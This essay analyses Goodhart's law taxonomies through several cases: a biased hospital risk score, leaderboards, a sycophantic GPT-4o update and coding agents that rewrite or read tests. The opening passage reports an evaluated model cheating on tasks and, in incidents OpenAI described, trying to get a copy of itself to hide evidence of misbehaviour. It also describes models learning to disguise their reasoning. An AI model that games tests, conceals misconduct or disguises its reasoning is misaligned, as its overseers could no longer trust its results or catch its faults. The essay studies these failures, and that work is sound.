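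Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Leaving them out assumes that they would have gone like the honest runs on the same task, which overestimates ability if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Rogero thinks models may cheat more severely when stuck, but Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easier. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain.

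METR's goal was to estimate ability on software tasks. Counting cheating as success would make sense only if METR wanted to know how often a model could get a high score by any means. METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

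The choice between the causal and adversarial labels affects how METR should interpret a better result next time. If a model only repeats exploits that happen to work, METR can repair the faulty tasks and run them again, and less cheating would mean a more accurate measurement. If the model adjusts to the people checking it, a drop in visible cheating could mean that it is hiding the cheating better. METR had some reason to worry about concealment, because OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

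For now, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious and that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model could learn this without having any goal. Rogero notes that when developers penalize a model for suspicious reasoning, it can learn to disguise the reasoning and keep exploiting the tests. METR credits OpenAI with not penalizing the model's reasoning in training. But it says an outside evaluator cannot rule out learned evasion by testing a finished model, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

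## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals used a commercial risk score to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much patients would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The fault lay in the choice of what to measure, and nobody had tampered with the measure, as coding agents can do with a test.

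### From need to cost

The hospitals ran care programmes that gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospitals wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because they could not observe that benefit in advance, they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers used future cost to stand in for need. The score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, so need is the goal V and cost is the proxy U.

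The score used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending the next year. It left out race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were used on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

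Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the score's inputs, its predictions and what its developer had trained it to predict, along with the patients' later bills and health records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
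| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking it against later bills would have revealed little wrong. The disparity arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

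A count of diagnosed conditions can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were less healthy at every level of the score.

### Who a corrected score would select

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

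These percentages are shares of the selected group, not a Black patient's chance of selection. The simulation also used patients' actual illnesses, which no one can know in advance. New scores that the researchers trained on the hospital's data give a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each new score.

| What the score predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
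|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although that share was still well below 46.5%. Total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that mainly wanted to save money. Care programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and the score trained on avoidable costs was better at identifying the patients who would have those emergencies.

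Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained the model to predict a combined index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include this change in a future version.

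### No collapse to explain

The 2018 definition requires optimization to cause the collapse, but here cost already understated Black patients' need before any hospital used the score. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less spending than white patients with the same need. An analyst who used cost to compare the health of the two groups, outside any programme, would have made the same mistake. In Atlanta's schools, by contrast, answer sheets were a reasonable record of students' answers until teachers' jobs depended on them.

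The tests for the four categories don't identify a cause either. The hospital selected patients and did not intervene to raise their costs, so the failure isn't causal. Nothing suggests that patients, doctors or the manufacturer manipulated the score. The simulated correction raised the share of Black patients at every threshold above the median, so milder selection would not have removed the bias.

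Stricter selection can still do more harm without changing the relation between cost and need. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally sick, and need in each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Cost equals need in one group and need minus 0.5 in the other, which has worse access to care.

| Patients selected | Share from the group with worse access |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% |
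| Cost above 0 | 38% |
| Cost above 1 | 30% |
| Cost above 2 | 21% |

At any given cost, patients with worse access to care are 0.5 units sicker. A stricter threshold doesn't change this gap, but it excludes more of these patients because few people in either group have very high costs.

The real hospital's figures looked less alarming because its Black patients were sicker on average. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the group above the 97th percentile. Someone comparing only these two figures might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

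Some writers use Goodhart's law more broadly. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out that training a model on a measure makes that measure a target by definition. On that view, cost became a target as soon as the developer trained the model to predict it. But then every model trained on an imperfect measure would be a Goodhart failure, and the term would no longer distinguish a thermometer that always reads two degrees low from one that a child has warmed on a radiator. Thomas and Uminsky themselves discuss poor proxies separately from gaming.

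### Access as an ignored cause

The 2018 paper does have a model that resembles the hospital case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an "ignored additional cause", in which something besides the goal also affects the proxy:

proxy = goal + X + noise

Access to care fits the role of X well. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, likewise warn that a model of health need must account for how access affects cost, even if nobody has measured access. The failure would then count as regressional or extremal, depending on how X is distributed.

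An invented example shows how far this helps. Suppose need has a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 1. Half the patients have good access to care, which adds 1 unit to their costs, and the rest have poor access, which subtracts 1. If a hospital knows about the noise but not about access, it would estimate that a patient whose cost is 6 units above average has a need 4.8 units above average. The correct estimate is 4.0 for a patient with good access and 5.6 for one with poor access.

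Discounting the score, the usual remedy for regressional error, would not help the patients with poor access. Two patients with the same score would get the same discount, so the hospital would select the same people as before. The extremal label also fits poorly. The gap is 1.6 units at every score, so cost was not a fair measure for both groups even in the ordinary range.

Calling the failure regressional is therefore consistent with the 2018 model, but it only restates that cost is an imperfect measure of need. One could also dispute whether regressional error is an example of Goodhart's law at all.

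### When better cost predictions make things worse

A later analysis provides better evidence for a Goodhart effect. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The simple model used 128 measures of current health. The complex model added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150 inputs.

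They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

This can happen because some information helps to predict cost but not need. Suppose cost equals need plus access, where need and access are independent and each has variance 1. A patient's diagnoses measure need with an error that also has variance 1. The table gives the average squared error of the best prediction of cost, judged first against cost and then against need.

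| Inputs | Error in predicting cost | Error in predicting need |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagnoses and access | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Including access as an input removes most of the error in predicting cost, but it also makes the prediction vary with something unrelated to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that are linear in the added input. Leaving the input out gives better predictions of need if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with higher cost but is either associated with lower need or unrelated to need.

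They also prove that if cost differed from need only by independent noise, more information would generally improve predictions of both. Ordinary regressional error therefore can't explain why the complex model did worse.

The result looks more like Goodhart's law if the choice is between models instead of between patients. The proxy is then how accurately a model predicts cost, and the goal is how well it finds sick patients. Adding inputs should make the cost predictions more accurate, but in this comparison it made the model worse at finding sick patients. Using fewer inputs is a milder form of optimization and does less damage, which is the test for an extremal failure.

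But the simple model also predicted cost, so it started with a biased measure. The comparison doesn't reproduce the commercial score either, because that score used past costs but not race, while the complex model used both. The most reasonable reading is that cost was a poor measure from the start and that optimizing a model to predict it can make the resulting errors worse.

### Why changing the predicted variable worked

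Each reading leads to a different repair.

| Reading | Repair | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional error from noise | Discount the score | The hospital selects the same patients |
| Regressional error from an ignored cause | Remove the effect of access on cost | Less bias, if someone can measure access |
| Extremal failure | Select less strictly, or use fewer inputs | More sick patients get places, but some bias remains |
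| Poor measure from the start | Predict something closer to need | The excess illness fell by 84% in the manufacturer's data |

For the second repair, the developer has to estimate how access changes cost and then subtract that effect. If the developer only adds access as an input and keeps predicting cost, the predictions of need may get worse, as in the example above.

Obermeyer and the manufacturer found the fourth repair by defining the goal, measuring it separately from cost, and comparing the two within each group. They could then keep the same patients, inputs and training method and change only the predicted variable. They did not need a Goodhart label to do this, because the four categories explain how pressure can spoil a good measure, and cost was already a bad one.

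The new variable is also imperfect. Thomas and Uminsky describe an earlier study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer in which a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy helped predict a stroke. The records showed who was diagnosed with a stroke rather than who had one, and the model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care. Counts of chronic conditions have a similar weakness, so a score trained on them could still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care.

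A true Goodhart failure could also affect those counts later. If places depend on recorded conditions, a doctor who wants a place for a patient has a reason to record more conditions. The adversarial label would then be useful, because the hospital would need to check the records as well as the choice of variable.

### Checks on such scores since 2019

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, used the hospital case to test AEquity, a method that looks for biased outcomes before anyone trains a full model. The study compared three outcomes (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased one. The method still requires someone to have recorded a better outcome than cost.

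Federal rules also required developers of certified health software to describe their decision tools in plain language by the end of 2024, including each tool's output, intended use and training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital that compared a tool's output with its intended use could have seen that a score meant to find need was predicting cost.

From 28 December 2026, a new rule removes these disclosure requirements and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the government wanted to reduce the burden on developers, and that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and market expectations. A hospital may therefore have to negotiate for information that developers previously had to provide.

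The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires covered health organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce their risk of discrimination. The score in the 2019 study would probably be covered because it used age and sex. A score that used only past bills could be just as biased, and this duty would not apply to it, although the general ban on discrimination would still cover its use.

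Before the May 2025 compliance date, the American College of Radiology reported that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. In June 2026, after a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, the federal health department said that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

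## What the sorted cases show about the categories

Most of the seven failures fit more than one label. For each failure, the table lists the plausible labels, a fact that would help decide between them, and a repair that someone used or tested.

| Case | Plausible labels | Deciding fact | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| British money-supply targets | Causal, extremal, adversarial | Whether banks and companies acted because the authorities relied on M3 | Limits on deposits, and later no target for broad money |
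| Altered test scores | Adversarial, causal | Whether the regulator is the district or the teacher | Monitors in schools |
| Longer answers | Extremal, causal, regressional | Whether padding a short answer improves it | A reward that discourages unnecessary length |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Causal, extremal | Whether a little training on users' ratings makes answers more helpful | Rollback, then tests for sycophancy |
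| Private leaderboard tests | Regressional, adversarial | Whether the company knew that its variants were equally good | Fresh votes after release |
| Coding agents | Causal, adversarial | Whether the agent adjusts to what it believes about its grader | Hidden or locked tests |
| Hospital risk score | None, or regressional | Whether cost tracked need equally well before anyone used the score | Predicting health as well as cost |

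Researchers have settled the last of these facts by showing that cost already understated Black patients' need. For the monetary targets, the leaderboard and the coding agents, the missing fact is what somebody knew or how they would respond. An experiment could settle the cases of padding and flattery. More evidence would not settle the case of the altered test scores, because the label depends on whose point of view the analyst takes.

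### Why one failure fits several labels

"Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how a proxy diverges from a goal, while "adversarial" describes who causes the divergence, so a failure can be both causal and adversarial. Manheim himself later separated the two kinds of label. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists regressional, extremal and causal failures as ones that can affect a single agent, and puts adversarial failures on a separate list of failures that involve several agents.

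That paper changes the meaning of "causal" again. Manheim and Garrabrant had written that a causal failure can occur without any misunderstanding, but in the later paper, the agent in a causal failure acts on an incorrect model of the causes.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a narrower version, in which the proxy and the goal share a cause and raising the proxy leaves that cause unchanged. The paper applies all four labels to coding agents, with some examples from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of exploits on command-line tasks. Its definitions differ enough from the 2018 ones to change the result.

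| Failure | Label given by Belenky and colleagues | Closest label under the older definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to make a program fast, an agent writes fast code that nobody can maintain | Regressional | Extremal |
| A program passes the checks without doing the work | Extremal | Causal, by metric manipulation |
| An agent reads the checking program to find the expected answers | Adversarial | Causal, and adversarial if the agent has the required goal and knowledge |
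| A chatbot trained on people's ratings agrees too readily | Adversarial | Causal |

In the chatbot example, Belenky and colleagues treat the training signal as the adversary. A training signal has no goal, so it can't be the competing agent that Garrabrant described. Belenky and colleagues can define their terms as they like, but a reader who finds "extremal" in two papers can't assume it means the same thing in both.

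Another paper, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarizes the four labels as a way to separate benign drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. The British treasurers don't fit either description, because they weren't looking for a gap and the growth in M3 they helped cause wasn't benign.

Agreed definitions would remove only some of this confusion. Analysts would still have to decide how much regressional error is enough to label a case regressional, and whom to treat as the regulator. Sometimes the data also fit two mechanisms equally well, as when heavy-tailed errors look like an extremal failure.

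### Objections from people who tried to use it

According to a 2019 critique on the forum LessWrong, regressional error isn't an example of Goodhart's law. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so a coach who picks the tallest player won't always get the best one, even if seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones. But height was an imperfect measure before the coach relied on it and is no worse afterwards, so its correlation with ability hasn't collapsed.

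The critic admitted that the correlation between proxy and goal falls among the highest scorers, but doubted that this was what Garrabrant had in mind. A calculation supports that doubt. In the basic regressional example with equal variances, the correlation falls to about 0.31 among options with U above 3, but it is even lower, about 0.20, among options with U within 0.5 of the average. Correlation falls within any narrow range of scores, whether or not anyone has optimized, because U varies less there. The expected value of the goal still rises by half a unit for each extra unit of U, both at the top of the range and in the middle.

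The critic preferred to count only failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation. This would exclude the coach's mistake but probably keep the heavy-tailed cases, in which stronger selection makes the goal fall. The leaderboard would be borderline, because readers could estimate the inflation in a company's rating if they knew how many variants it had tested, but they usually don't.

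The critique also called the adversarial category too broad. It suggested separating incentives whose best outcome is wrong from incentives that lead the agent astray before it reaches the best outcome. In an example of the second kind, a programmer trained an agent to cross a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt but carried no penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were rare, so the agent learned to leave quickly. The critique also suggested a category for corrupted information, such as the earnings that Fannie Mae executives inflated when their bonuses depended on them. Atlanta's altered answer sheets would belong there too.

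Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had drawn a clearer connection between regressional error and the way correlations weaken in the tails. He accepted that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other categories and needed more work. He also said that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

The reply largely concedes that the adversarial category needs dividing. It doesn't settle whether regressional error belongs in the taxonomy, which depends on how one defines a collapse. The critic's narrower definition is closer to what Goodhart wrote, but the wider one is more useful to someone about to act on a high score, because the score will probably be too high whatever the error is called.

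Krakovna and Kumar had a similar difficulty when they tried to match the labels to another classification of AI safety problems, which distinguishes what designers want, what they specify and what the system's behaviour shows it to be pursuing. They matched regressional and extremal failures to the gap between what designers want and what they specify, and causal failures to the gap between the specification and the behaviour. They couldn't confidently place adversarial failures, because an adversary can exploit either gap.

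Krakovna later wrote that she still endorsed the match and that working on it had clarified her own understanding. But few people had discussed it, and she concluded that connecting such classifications was less valuable than she had thought. The lack of discussion is evidence about readers' interest, but it doesn't show whether the labels help someone explain a real failure.

In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, Ben Pace applied the labels to a problem of his own, in which people judge how well they reason by how often others agree with them. A manager, for example, might notice that people agree more when he speaks forcefully, conclude that force makes him a better communicator, and seek more power. Pace first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. He also invited readers to argue that it was extremal.

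The case is easier to classify if we separate the mechanism from the people. The manager raises agreement in a way that bypasses good reasoning, so the mechanism is causal in the 2017 sense. Employees who pretend to agree to win his favour are adversaries, and they raise agreement in a similar way. Agreement from employees who are only intimidated is equally worthless as evidence, but those employees are not adversaries.

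Pace also suspected that regressional and extremal errors were the same error at different scales. He kept both labels because they lead to different advice. For example, warning someone against overvaluing people who share his background is more useful than warning him against becoming the dictator of a small country to hear more agreement.

### Three alternatives, tried on two cases

Manheim's list for several agents has five entries:

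- Accidental steering, in which agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not foresee.
- Coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- Adversarial optimization, in which one agent exploits the weaknesses of another's model.
- Input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option, in which an opponent interferes directly with the system that the victim runs on or relies on.

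Accidental steering fits the British treasurers well. Manheim illustrates it with two pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. He also models a goal that improves as agents' combined effort rises, then drops sharply once that effort passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 12 and each agent contributes 3. Four agents raise the goal by 12. A fifth brings the total effort to 15, and the goal ends up 15 below where it started. No agent could have caused the drop alone. One company that borrowed £1 million to redeposit it would likewise not have disturbed the relation between M3 and income, but many companies doing so could.

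The leaderboard fits input filtering, because readers see only the best score. This label leads directly to the repair that Singh and colleagues asked for, publishing every score. It gives no reason to collect fresh votes, because it doesn't account for noise.

Justin Shovelain and Mateusz Bagiński, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classify Goodhart failures by the mistake in the regulator's beliefs. They start from a causal diagram in which an intervention affects a target and the target affects a measure. A regulator can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), about the size or form of an effect (function), or about the part left to chance (randomness).

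The Bank of England's equation for the demand for money left out the gap between lending and deposit rates, which is a mistake of structure. If the Bank had included the gap but underestimated its effect, the mistake would have been one of function. If it had included the gap and estimated its effect correctly, but expected smaller random swings in bank lending than occurred, the mistake would have been one of randomness.

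Shovelain and Bagiński also distinguish three reasons a belief can be mistaken. It may have been wrong from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the regulator's own action may have made it wrong. The British case is again ambiguous, because the equation never included the gap and so was wrong from the start, yet it worked until the Bank's own reform moved the gap. Shovelain and Bagiński accept that, strictly speaking, an intervention can't break a complete causal diagram and only seems to when something is missing from the diagram.

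The leaderboard case could also fall under either randomness or structure in Shovelain and Bagiński's scheme. Readers assume the error in a rating is random, when a company has selected for it. The randomness category includes a similar mistake, treating adversarially selected noise as random. But when Shovelain and Bagiński translate Garrabrant's labels into their own terms, they describe regressional error as a direct link from the intervention to the measure, and links belong to structure.

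Their scheme can include the hospital score, as a missing variable that was a problem from the start, but it also includes a great deal else. One of their examples is the old belief that planets move in circles, which didn't involve optimizing a proxy. They also treat adversarial Goodhart as one of the ways conditions can change after the regulator has learned a relation. An analyst then doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, but loses the warning that an adversary will probably respond to the next control as well.

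A third option follows from Manheim's reply to the 2019 critique. An analyst can ask two different questions: which mechanism separated the proxy from the goal, and whose action triggered it. That person might be the regulator, someone adapting without regard to the proxy, or someone exploiting the regulator's reliance on the proxy.

| Scheme | British money-supply targets | Private leaderboard tests |
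|---|---|---|
| Four labels | Causal and partly extremal; adversarial under the corset | Regressional; adversarial if the company knew |
| Manheim's five modes | Accidental steering | Input filtering |
| Shovelain and Bagiński | Structure | Randomness or structure |
| Two questions | An intervention changed the relation; the authorities began it, and treasurers adapted | Selection on noise; the company did the selecting |

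The two questions give the most complete answers in this comparison because they account for the noise that input filtering leaves out and cover treasurers who had never heard of M3. They also allow both of the labels that researchers have given to coding agents. But they don't help when the data can't distinguish the mechanisms, and the first question remains unanswered for the hospital score.

### Narrower schemes for AI

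Several recent classifications cover only AI systems, so a central bank couldn't use them. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect reward hacking, sorts cases by visible behaviour. Its five forms include gaming the style of an answer, passing a check without a real solution, and changing the code that computes the reward. For example, a model games style if it adds superlatives to a recommendation letter because the score counts positive words. Observers can see this without working out causes or guessing at a goal, so they would probably agree on these labels more often.

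*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts reward hacks by where the exploit occurs: in an answer's surface features, in the model's reasoning shortcuts, in the evaluator, or in the environment of tools and tests. This puts long answers and flattery together, and the grouping is reasonable because both exploit surface features that people tend to like. But it doesn't distinguish a feature that helps up to a point from one that never helps, and a developer needs to know which kind a feature is before deciding how far to discourage it.

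*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates failures caused by a flawed reward, which designers have to revise, from those caused by a loose environment, where they have to fix bugs or add constraints. A coding agent that rewrites its tests could fit either group, because a developer could penalize the edits or lock the files. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

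*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) names two kinds of gaming after Goodhart and Campbell. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. In its "Campbell regime", the agent makes its work harder to evaluate. Rewriting a test fits neither, because the Goodhart regime assumes a fixed evaluation and the Campbell regime excludes changes to the evaluator's code. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

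A 2022 scheme by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), also sorts the proxies themselves, by three types of error. In a misweighting error, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to represent the same concept. In a scope error, it covers only part of the relevant time or area.

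These types fit two cases that the four labels handle badly. The changed weights in OpenAI's reward look like misweighting, and using cost as a proxy for medical need is an ontological error. Both descriptions apply before anyone optimizes, so they can't explain why a proxy that once worked later failed.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximizing a proxy does harm, and doesn't sort the failures into categories. In one example, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative.

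| Start | True value at the start | End | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | x = 4.25, y = 0 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | x = 4.25, y = 0 | 4.25 |

Maximizing happiness drives beauty to zero in both rows. This leaves the first person worse off and the second slightly better off, although the proxy, the goal and the limits are identical. A label for the type of proxy therefore can't show whether optimizing it was a mistake. The second person would still have done better to stop early, because if only happiness rises at first, the value reaches 6 at x = 4 and y = 2, before they have to give up any beauty.

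### Whether sorters would agree

No published study seems to have measured how often two people give the same failure the same Goodhart label, though such a study would be simple. Suppose two sorters each give one label to each of the same 40 failures. The table below shows invented results, with the first sorter's labels in the rows and the second's in the columns.

| | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
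|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extremal | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

They agree on 24 of the 40 failures, or 60%. Some of this would happen by chance. Each sorter used the first two labels 8 times and the last two 12 times, so labels handed out at random in these proportions would match 26% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

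kappa = (0.60 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Of the 16 disagreements, 9 are between causal and adversarial. If the study counted those two as one label, agreement would rise to 83% and kappa to 0.69. This would suggest that the sorters understood the events in much the same way but didn't know whether to name the mechanism or the actor. With 40 failures, the margin of error on the original kappa is about ±0.21. With only the seven cases in the opening table, it would be about ±0.49, which is far too wide to measure agreement reliably.

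Giving each failure only one label is also unrealistic, since Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. Sorters could instead answer yes or no for each label. But if both sorters said yes to the regressional label for all 40 failures, the agreement expected by chance would be perfect too, and the formula that corrects for chance would divide zero by zero. The study could avoid this by asking whether regressional error accounts for most of the shortfall.

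It should also ask each person to sort the same failures again a few weeks later. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a study of people who label texts for language research, found that researchers rarely report whether labellers agree with themselves, and that the labellers in its own experiments often didn't. Pace's three changes of mind suggest that self-consistency would matter for the Goodhart labels too.

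Belenky and colleagues propose labelling each exploit in Terminal-Wrench with its Goodhart category and the fault that made it possible, but they leave this to future work. The collection has 3,632 records of exploits, which is plenty for a study of agreement. However, its creators told the agents to look for exploits. An agent that finds one is following instructions, so it isn't clear whose goal has failed. Exploits that agents found without being told to look for them would make a better test.

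### Whether a label predicts the repair

Belenky and colleagues say that the categories matter because each implies a different way to reduce the problem, although they don't list the remedies. The seven cases only partly support this claim.

The leaderboard best supports the idea that the labels help in choosing a remedy. The regressional label leads to collecting fresh votes, and the adversarial label leads to limits on what companies can hide. The case of the long answers is also encouraging, because separating the alpha and beta terms produced a prediction about which part retraining could fix. In Atlanta, the "adversarial" label alone offered no general remedy, but identifying the causal mechanism, metric manipulation, pointed to protecting the answer sheets. Hiding the tests from the coding agents worked well regardless of whether they were adversaries. The labels gave little help with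 the money targets and none with the hospital score, where the developer needed to predict something else.

All of these matches come from hindsight, and it's easy to find a label for a repair that has already worked. A fair test would be to teach half of a group the four labels, then give everyone the facts of a failure up to the moment someone noticed it and ask them to propose a repair. If the people who learned the labels proposed repairs that worked more often, the labels would be worth teaching. The other half is needed for comparison because a sensible person might think of monitors, hidden tests or fresh votes without any labels.

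Some repairs don't depend on the category. After summarizing the four labels, Thomas and Uminsky group their own cases under other headings, such as gaming and short-term thinking. They recommend using several measures, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those whom the measures affect. They describe English hospitals with a target for emergency department waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were. The survey would reveal a problem whether the hospitals had falsified their records, redefined waiting, or measured it badly.

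In the other cases, too, people identified the failure largely by checking a separate measure of the goal. Chicago's retest exposed cheating, the gold model exposed overoptimization, and blood pressure readings supported the finding that Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested. But having several measures doesn't help if someone combines them badly, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o's reward signals.

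### Whether a label reveals something missed

A label can be useful even if it doesn't determine the repair, as long as it makes someone notice a cause they had overlooked. The regressional label does this for the leaderboard. The public dispute was largely about fairness and motive, but the label shows that even an honest company's best rating will be too high. For the long answers, the causal label suggests a test missing from the original study, which is to lengthen an answer without adding information.

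Pace reports a benefit of this kind from the causal category, which he found the most useful of the four. He first listed many examples under it, then noticed that they reflected three beliefs: that a discussion has gone badly if it doesn't end in agreement, that disagreeing with someone shows that one's own reasoning is bad, and that people who don't try to agree are bad at reasoning. The category helped him even though he remained unsure about its boundary with regressional error. He found the extremal category the most surprising but on average the least useful.

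Labels can also draw attention away from a cause. Sorting Atlanta's failure as metric manipulation explains the false scores but not the lessons that students missed because of them. An analyst who debates whether the hospital score was regressional or extremal may take longer to ask why anyone was predicting cost. Nor would any of the four labels prompt someone to look at how this year's score sets next year's target. Thomas and Uminsky cite Bevan and Hood's study of England's health care system, which draws on forms of gaming known from Soviet production targets. One was the ratchet effect, in which a wise director met 105% of the plan but never 125%, presumably because a larger success would have raised the next target. Atlanta's targets also rose with each year's results.

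### The case for keeping the four labels

The best argument for the labels is that they can work as a checklist, and the items on a checklist don't have to exclude each other. Someone who investigates a failed measure can ask whether the high scores were partly luck, whether the pressure went beyond familiar conditions, whether someone raised the score without improving what it was meant to measure, and whether anyone gained from misleading the regulator. The questions are easy to ask, and each points to different evidence. Answering yes to two of them is a useful finding, so on this view the overlap that critics object to does little harm.

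The alternatives also have drawbacks. Manheim's five modes still can't explain the damage without the single-agent mechanisms. Shovelain and Bagiński's scheme combines three kinds of mistake with three reasons to make nine cells, and both test cases remained ambiguous. The classifications built for AI are easier to apply but don't extend to schools or monetary policy. The four labels have been used since 2018 in work on economics, education and machine learning, and they let someone who studies reward models recognize a problem that schools met decades earlier. Even the 2019 critic admitted having no better classification and came to think that mixing statistical categories with one about agents might be the best anyone could do.

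Disagreements over the labels can also be useful, but only if people go on to collect the evidence that would settle them. People who disagree about whether padding is extremal or causal know what experiment to run, and people who disagree about whether a company was an adversary know which records to request.

An investigator can use the four questions as a checklist even if another investigator would draw the boundaries between categories elsewhere. Counting failures by category requires more precision. A claim that most failures of coding agents are adversarial, or that extremal failures have become more common, would mean little until somebody shows that different people sort the same cases in the same way.
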